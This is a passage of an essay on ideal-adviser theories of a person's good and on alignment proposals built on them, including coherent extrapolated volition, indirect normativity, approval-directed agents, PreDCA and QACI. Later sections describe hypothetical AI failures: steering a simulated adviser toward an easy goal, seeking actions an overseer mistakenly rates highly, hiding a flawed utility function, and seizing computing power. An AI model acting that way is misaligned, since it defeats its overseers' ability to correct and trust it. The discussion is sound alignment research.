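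Sobel's 2009 paper reviews the answers that Enoch considered. The most obvious is that informed wishes give better results, since a person with informed wishes wouldn't want the petrol. Enoch replied that many theories could fit the same results, so a theory needs some other support. The philosopher David Lewis had suggested that people already trust their wishes more when they know their options well. Enoch thought they do so because they assume, rightly or wrongly, that there are independent facts about value to discover. He accepted that his argument doesn't count against philosophers who offer informed wishes as a replacement for the ordinary idea of value. Sobel notes that many defenders, including Brandt, Lewis and Railton, had presented their accounts this way.

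Sobel's own answer is that information directs a person's wish at the real option instead of an imagined one. In Horne's example, someone who longs to be a famous athlete may want only the life they imagine, without the endless training and public scrutiny. Telling them about those things doesn't require an independent fact about which life is best. The ice-cream tester likewise cleanses the person's palate without knowing which flavour the person should prefer. Enoch was not convinced and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

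Sobel's answer seems convincing when the adviser is given information about what a life would be like. It gives less support for making the adviser calmer, kinder or more consistent, because those changes could affect how much the adviser values company and independence.

In Railton's account, what a fully informed self would want is more like a watch that tracks an independent time. He holds that facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances both make clear liquids good for him and explain what Lonnie-Plus would want. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that this works less well for things that are good in themselves. Clear liquids are good for Lonnie because they restore his health. But suppose David, another unhappy traveller, is staying near a music festival, and listening to music would be good for him for its own sake. Zhuang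 asks what facts could make the music good for him in that way.

If only David's informed self can tell, the account relies on an unexplained personal wish and becomes circular. If the explanation is that David already wants to hear music, his good depends on his present state of mind, which Railton wanted to avoid. If the explanation is that he would become a music lover once informed, he may have no reason to go now, while he does not enjoy music. This last point is persuasive if David would have to change a great deal before he enjoyed the music, but much weaker if he would enjoy the first song, as with the pineapple.

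### When ideal selves disagree

Even with perfect information, there may be many possible advisers. Horne describes an agent called Greenie, who wants health, happiness, good relationships and, above all, to protect the environment. These wishes could lead her to become a marine biologist, a climate scientist, a banker who funds green technology, or a violent eco-terrorist who finds the work meaningful and loves her comrades. If a person's good depends only on her own wishes, no outside moral rule excludes the eco-terrorist's life.

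A single ideal self might see all these lives as equally good and so have no advice to give. If no single self can appreciate them all, Greenie has several ideal selves who disagree, and some would be horrified by the others.

A designer could give the most authority to the ideal self closest to the actual Greenie, but would have to choose among many measures of closeness, such as how many of her values survive, how strong they are, or how long she has held them. Horne also objects that idealising was meant to correct the actual person, so resemblance to her is a strange reason to give one adviser more authority.

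Horne therefore considers a vote. Suppose seven ideal selves rank three lives as follows:

| Number of selves | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Eco-terrorist | Marine biologist | Climate scientist |
| 2 | Marine biologist | Climate scientist | Eco-terrorist |
| 2 | Climate scientist | Marine biologist | Eco-terrorist |

If each self votes only for its first choice, the eco-terrorist wins with three votes, although four of the seven rank that life last. Under the Borda count, which gives two points for a first choice, one for a second and none for a third, the marine biologist wins with 9 points to 6 for each of the others. Horne expects that some voting rule could overcome the technical problems, and that the more extreme lives would usually lose.

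Horne objects to voting mainly because it separates people from their own reasons. Hardly anyone could work out how their ideal selves would vote. Even if they learned the result, it might not move them, because different ideal selves could have supported it for incompatible reasons. Having an AI calculate the result wouldn't make them care about it.

The designer could instead let the person decide how the adviser should be idealised. If the person decides by their present preferences, nothing can correct a bad choice. For example, someone who wants to avoid all disturbing facts would get an ignorant adviser. If an idealised version of the person decides, the designer first has to choose how to idealise that version. It isn't enough that the idealised person approves of the process that produced them, because converts usually approve of their conversion and a brainwashed person may be grateful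 for the brainwashing.

Horne prefers to give the actual person the final choice at a later stage. In his trusteeship solution, the person imagines meeting all their ideal selves and decides which one to trust. The chosen self then acts like a trustee, free to decide what to pursue on the person's behalf. One objection is that the actual person is too ill-informed to choose. Horne replies that every candidate is already fully informed and coherent, so none of the choices would be irrational, but this still leaves Greenie able to pick the eco-terrorist.

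Horne's account requires the actual person to have a definite response to this imagined meeting. But real people can't consider a million candidates at once, and their choice may depend on whom they meet first. If Greenie met the marine biologist and the eco-terrorist, for example, she might choose whichever she met first.

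## Building an AI's objective on an idealised adviser

A philosopher can define a person's good as what a fully informed version of that person would advise, without explaining how anyone would obtain the advice. An AI needs a calculation it can at least approximate. For example, a chess program can't compute anything from the instruction to play good moves, but if a good move is defined as one that lets the player force checkmate, the program can estimate which moves are good, even though no computer can search every possible game.

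For an idealised adviser, the designer has to specify who the person is, how to turn that person into the adviser, and what the AI does with the answer. Much depends on what the adviser knows, when the calculation takes the person from the world, and how much time and computing power the adviser gets. Five proposals choose as follows:

| Proposal | Who advises | What they know | When they come from | Time and computing power |
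|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Everyone alive | Everything the AI knows | When the AI starts | Enough to consider all the arguments, at the AI's speed |
| Indirect normativity | One simulated person | What they knew, plus whatever they work out | When the simulation starts | Practically unlimited |
| Approval-directed agents | An overseer | The AI's present situation | Each decision | A few hours, or more if needed |
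| PreDCA | People who could have prevented the AI | What the AI knows | Before the AI starts | None, because the AI only infers their goals |
| QACI | Many copies of one user | What the user knew, plus notes from other copies | One day before the AI starts | One day per copy, with any number of copies |

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) begins *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition. To find the volition, an AI takes a model of Fred's mind, adds the missing fact and predicts what he would choose.

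One extra fact is not enough to settle what a very powerful AI should do, so Yudkowsky's AI would ask what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. In one example, Fred wishes to be a better person but decides to kill Steve. He says he is doing it because Steve hurts others, though his real motive is hatred, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If the AI predicts that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

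Such predictions become less reliable the further they go, so Yudkowsky proposes three measures of how much to trust them. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is how much it contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the actual person.

The AI acts where many people's volitions agree, and it needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose people's distant future selves have an 80% chance of prizing cheesecake for reasons nobody alive can understand. The AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop them from destroying the cheesecake they have. Where it can't predict what people will decide, it should leave their options open. If the whole extrapolation is too chaotic, it should stop or call a programmer.

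Yudkowsky intends all this only as a first step. The programmers need a procedure good enough to find out which procedure people would prefer, and the preferred procedure can then replace the first. He soon doubted that the rules about agreement belonged in the first step, because a procedure that requires broad compromise is hard to replace, even with a better one.

### Whether the adviser presupposes the answer

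Railton's adviser is a fully informed version of oneself who makes no errors in choosing means to ends. But whether a choice of means is an error depends on the ends, which the adviser is supposed to supply. The definition therefore seems to assume the theory of value it is meant to produce.

A designer can reply that the ends come from the actual person. The AI divides its model of the person into beliefs and aims, replaces the beliefs with more accurate ones, and works out the choice again. This needs no outside theory of value, but it does need a way to tell beliefs from aims, and behaviour alone doesn't provide one. Two explanations fit Fred's request equally well:

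| Why Fred asks for box A | What he would choose if he knew the diamond was in box B |
|---|---|
| He wants the diamond and thinks it is in box A | Box B |
| He wants to avoid the diamond and thinks it is in box B | Box A |

Fred's disappointment when he opens box A would favour the first explanation. But the AI can use that evidence only if it assumes that people are usually disappointed when they fail to get what they want. The assumption is reasonable, but the designer has to build it in, along with many less obvious ones.

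Improving the person in other ways requires more judgement. Greater self-control, for example, gives one part of a person more power over another, and somebody has to decide which part. Yudkowsky raises this question in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on Arbital, a website about AI alignment. He concedes that even "know more" seems to be a complicated and value-laden term. He suggests building an AI that has learned what people mean by their instructions, then asking it to do the extrapolation.

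That AI would start from people's present idea of an improvement, so the circularity remains. How much this matters depends on whether different starting points lead to the same outcome. Yudkowsky leaves open whether they would, or whether they would lead to several outcomes, each endorsed by the advisers it produces. In the second case, the programmers' first definition would decide the outcome, however sincere that endorsement was.

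### When billions of advisers disagree

Greenie's seven ideal selves disagreed even about one life. Adler's *Aggregating Moral Preferences* (2016) examines the same problem for theories that define moral facts by the preferences of a community of advisers. Each adviser ranks the options from morally best to worst, and a rule combines the rankings.

If idealisation makes everyone's ranking identical, the rule for combining rankings is trivial. Adler considers the case where any combination of rankings is possible. He requires, among other things, that an option everyone prefers ranks higher, that all advisers count equally, and that the comparison of two options depends only on how the advisers rank those two. With three or more options, only the Unanimity Rule meets all his conditions. It leaves two options unranked when the advisers disagree about them. Majority voting becomes possible if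 the advisers can disagree only in limited ways, but Adler shows that two further conditions exclude it.

The Unanimity Rule would give Greenie no advice, since at least two of her seven selves dissent from every comparison. With eight billion advisers, the chance that nobody dissents is about 0.03%, even if each one dissents only once in a billion cases.

Coherent extrapolated volition avoids this result by counting how strongly people want things, which Adler's conditions exclude. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. But comparing strengths requires a common scale, and the outcome can depend heavily on that scale, as it did when the garden owner multiplied their stated rewards by ten. Where there is no agreement, the AI does not intervene. In Arbital's example, it would stop another AI from turning people into paperclips but wouldn't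 interfere with their choice of pizza toppings.

Advisers could also bargain, as in the parliament of versions. A bargain needs a fallback in case the talks fail, and in Nick Bostrom's original proposal the fallback is to make a random member dictator. Thomas Cederborg pointed out what this does if a few members sincerely want to harm the rest. Suppose 1% would create a world 100 times as bad for everyone else as the best world is good. For the other 99%, the fallback is worth:

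0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

They would do better to let the 1% use all the resources in return for doing no harm, an outcome worth 0. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out the random dictator as a fallback. He also said that unenhanced humans probably shouldn't try to extrapolate humanity's volition anyway.

Someone also has to decide who the advisers are. Yudkowsky would include everyone alive, even young children and people who have never heard of AI. He leaves out animals and the dead because, he argues, the extrapolated living can include them if that turns out to be right. A commenter on Arbital objected that others could argue just as well for including everyone who has ever lived, including future generations, or weighting people by their present influence. Yudkowsky hopes that giving everyone equal weight will prevent a fight over who controls the AI,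 but the commenter noted that it would reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved. This seems a serious problem for a proposal whose main advantage is supposed to be that people could agree on it in advance.

### A simulated person with time to think

A designer can avoid the voting problem by starting with one person. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Paul Christiano (2012) imagines a simulated human in an environment with an extremely powerful computer and as much time to think as they need. The person then writes a utility function, a rule that gives a number to each way the world could go. Christiano expresses the same idea in *Indirect decision theory*, where the value of a world is how good he would judge it to be after idealised reflection.

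The real AI only has to estimate the result of this simulation, which may be far beyond any computer to run. Some features of the result are easier to estimate than others. The AI could be fairly sure that the person's utility function would not favour killing everyone, long before it knew what they would write about animals or art.

Christiano claimed that, as far as he knew, the proposal was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

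Christiano later identified a weakness in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. A person who thinks for a very long time, or discovers that they are inside a thought experiment, might come to care less about the real world or become convinced that they live in a simulation. He considers this problem particularly severe for his 2012 proposal because the reflection that proposal describes is so outlandish.

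The length of the isolation matters because the person's values may change during it. Suppose, for illustration, that each year of isolated thought has a 1% chance of changing their values in a way they would now reject. The chance of such a change is about 1 in 200,000 over four hours, 63% over a century and 99.996% over a thousand years. But a short period also leaves less room for improvement. Some changes that the person would now reject may be moral progress, just as many slave owners would have rejected the idea of coming to oppose slavery. The designer can't distinguish progress from corruption by asking the person beforehand, because the person would reject both.

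The AI could also influence the simulated person. If the person tries to predict how the AI will behave before choosing its goal, then how the AI makes decisions affects the goal it receives. The AI would then have a reason to behave in whatever way leads the person to choose an easy goal. The person can prevent this by ignoring what the AI would do, but they have to do so for the whole period of reflection.

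### Approval of one action at a time

Christiano's approval-directed agents need much less reflection. The AI takes the action with the highest expected rating from an overseer called Hugh. In one version, the hypothetical Hugh understands the current situation and has a few hours to rate the action from 0 to 1. He judges only the next action, so he doesn't have to evaluate the whole future of the universe. His values are also unlikely to change much during a few hours at a desk under normal conditions.

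Hugh's knowledge can still cause problems. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. He expects Hugh to know for certain whether it will collapse. The table compares two ways for Hugh to rate the choices. The outcome values in the second row are made up.

| How Hugh rates | Expected rating for driving | Expected rating for waiting |
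|---|---|---|
| 1 for the better choice, 0 for the other | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1 for a safe crossing, 0.9 for waiting, −100 for a collapse | −0.01 | 0.9 |

Arthur drives under the first method, because a well-informed Hugh would probably prefer that, and waits under the second. Hugh could also avoid the problem by rating whether Arthur's choice was sensible given the information Arthur had. The adviser in the cabinet example needed the same correction.

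Christiano expects this design to fail gracefully. If Hugh were apathetic and rated actions carelessly, Arthur would do careless work, and people would notice and correct the mistake. An AI with the wrong utility function would instead have a reason to hide the error in it.

Arthur acts only on plans that both he and Hugh think are good. In chess, he would make the moves that Hugh thinks are good. Christiano's remedy is to strengthen Hugh gradually, with assistants, computers and advice from earlier versions of Arthur. This works only if each version of Hugh can recognise a real improvement in the next.

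Christiano is also unsure whether anyone can build such an agent without giving it goals of its own. If some part of Arthur pursued high ratings as a goal, it might look for actions that Hugh would mistakenly rate highly. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, which describes an agent that picks the action a human operator would consider good upon reflection, notes that both "the operator" and "upon reflection" still need formal definitions.

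### Finding the people who came before the AI

PreDCA is Vanessa Kosoy's attempt to define the operator mathematically. The AI considers many hypotheses about the universe, each of which implies that certain programs are running, including those that human brains run. For each program that behaves like an agent, the AI checks whether it could have prevented the AI's own code from ever running. If so, the agent is a precursor. The AI then identifies the human precursors, infers their goals and pursues a combination of those goals.

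The AI can't improve its score by manipulating people or replacing them with others who are easier to please, because the precursors' programs were running before it started. A drawback of the test is that an engineer who could have left the power off is a precursor, but a newborn baby in another country probably isn't. Yudkowsky's proposal would count the engineer and the baby equally.

The AI might also identify the wrong agent. Suppose that a powerful outsider runs a simulation of the AI and arranges things so that the outsider appears to be its user. If the AI can't tell whether it is in the simulation, it may serve the outsider. Kosoy's AI therefore discards any hypothesis in which a precursor is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. This check might fail if the simulation contains only a model of the human user that is too crude for the AI to recognise as an agent. Kosoy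 replies that the definition may have to count rough models of agents too.

PreDCA gives people the AI's knowledge but no time to reflect. Fred would get the box with the diamond, but the procedure has no step in which he could overcome his hatred of Steve. PreDCA also assumes that people have fairly consistent goals. Arbital describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No utility function fits all three choices. A helpful cook could let this person choose from all three toppings at once, or point out that the preferences are circular and ask again, but PreDCA would need a rule for choosing between these responses.

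The proposal depends on *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy's theory of how an agent can reason about a universe that contains the agent itself. In a later review, Kosoy writes that the strongest objection to the theory comes from its monotonicity principle. Roughly, under this principle an agent can't prefer that a program not run, but people do have such preferences, for example about a program that simulates a mind in pain. Kosoy writes that every known solution requires accepting some strange philosophical conclusion, but still considers the theory the best guess available.

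*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) renames the proposal physicalist superimitation and describes it as a hypothesised protocol for learning a user's values and acting on them. According to a later update, the wider programme still has more open problems than researchers to work on them.

### Asking what someone would have answered

The question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, also relies on a person from before the AI started, but it gives that person time to think. Tamsin Leake and Persson set out its mathematics in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*. A computer generates a large random file, about a gigabyte in the proposal's main illustration, and shows it to the user. The user spends a day at the computer and then saves an answer before the AI starts.

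The AI's goal depends on what the user would have answered on a recorded day if that day's random file had contained something else, such as a request for a good way to score the AI's actions. This hypothetical user can return either a finished formula or an expression that refers to another copy of the same day, with their notes in place of the random file. The user in that copy can pass notes to a further copy, so a single recorded day can support a very long investigation.

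The random file marks a place in the universe that the AI can't confuse with any other, because the file is a gigabyte long, or eight billion random bits. It contains no information about the user's values. Leake and Persson define the search with pairs of programs. In each pair, one program reads the file out of a complete description of the world, and the other replaces it with a different file. The formula gives more weight to pairs that are simple and fast, and to altered worlds that share more of their past with the real one. Two more files, one from before the question and one from after it, help identify the right moment. Genuine answers carry a code that would take the AI too much computation to produce.

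The search may still give some weight to the wrong place, such as a copy of the file in someone else's simulation. The formula combines the scores from every location the search finds. If it takes a weighted average and all scores lie between 0 and 1, an impostor with 1% of the weight can change the choice only between actions that the real user scores almost equally. Leake and Persson also consider a bargaining rule that would make threats from such impostors less effective.

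A hypothetical user can tell almost at once that they are hypothetical, because the real file is random and the chance that it begins with any given 20-character phrase is about 1 in 10⁴⁸. Christiano's concern about people who find themselves in a thought experiment therefore applies from the first minute. The proposal partly addresses this concern, because the user agreed to the plan beforehand and no copy lives through more than a day of it.

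The notes can still drift from one copy to the next. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day gets through about 120,000 words, or roughly 0.7 megabytes. A full gigabyte of notes would take almost four years to read, so each copy has to trust summaries that it can't check. Rare accidents also become likely over a long chain. If the user is hit by a lorry or spills coffee on the keyboard on one day in a million, a chain of a million days has only a 37% chance of avoiding all such accidents. Leake proposes putting slightly different versions of each question to 1,000 copies and comparing their answers. This helps with isolated accidents, but not with a persuasive bad idea that misleads most of the copies in the same way.

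The AI also has to act before it knows what the user would decide. The user would probably object to widespread destruction whatever else they decided, so an AI that is unsure of its goal has a reason to be careful. But it might be so careful that it never does anything, or it might seize a great deal of computing power to work out the user's decision sooner. An AI that could do this safely would already have most of the restraint that the proposal was meant to provide.

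### Evidence of what is good, or its definition

Whether the adviser's answer defines what is good or is only evidence of it matters most when an AI searches through many plans.

Suppose there are a million plans, of which 100 are good. The adviser approves 90% of the good plans and, by mistake, one in a thousand of the bad ones. This gives 90 good plans and about 1,000 bad ones with the adviser's approval:

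90/(90 + 1,000) ≈ 8%

An AI that treats the adviser's approval as evidence concludes that an approved plan is probably bad and looks for further evidence. A second adviser helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first, and another copy of the same simulated person may approve the same bad plans. If the AI instead treats approval as the definition of a good plan, it counts all 1,090 approved plans as good and has no reason to hesitate.

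Defining an AI's objective as whatever the adviser would recommend requires no outside standard, but the designer has to get the definition right before the AI acts on it, because any flaw becomes part of the goal. An AI that instead treats the advice as evidence about what is good needs an estimate of how often the adviser is wrong, which requires another source of evidence. It also needs a rule for what to do when the sources conflict.

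Yudkowsky combines the two. On Arbital, he identifies what is right with people's extrapolated volition, but he treats any program for computing it as fallible. If the program found that people didn't agree even on stopping an AI that turns everyone into paperclips, he would conclude that the programmers had chosen a silly definition. He also warns against trying a dozen definitions until one gives acceptable answers, because the one that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden, much as most of the approved plans were bad.

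Checking the result has a drawback too. If the ancient Greeks had built such an AI and looked at its plans, the lack of glorious deaths in battle might have horrified them into overruling a better morality than their own. Without that check, though, a programming error might have destroyed them. One of Yudkowsky's compromises is to let a single person see the plans and answer only yes or no.

Another safeguard is a second adviser, the extrapolated volition of the people who contributed to the project, which could reject the result. It might do so if, for example, 90% of humanity, even after extrapolation, wanted to own artificial beings that can suffer. After a rejection, the AI would repeat the calculation without the parts of people's volitions that would ignore everyone else if they had unchecked power. If the contributors' volition rejected that result too, the AI would shut down. Even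 with these safeguards, Yudkowsky considers the proposal far too difficult for a first advanced AI, which he thinks should carry out a limited task instead.

Approval-directed agents allow a more ordinary check, which is to ask the person whose judgment they predict. Christiano recommends that, when the stakes are high, Arthur sometimes ask the real Hugh, even if Arthur already predicts the answer correctly. If 100 such checks on similar questions found no wrong predictions, the error rate for questions of that kind would probably be below 3%. The check works when Arthur predicts what Hugh would conclude after a few hours of thought, because the real Hugh can spend those hours on the question, but not when Arthur predicts what Hugh would conclude after a thousand years.
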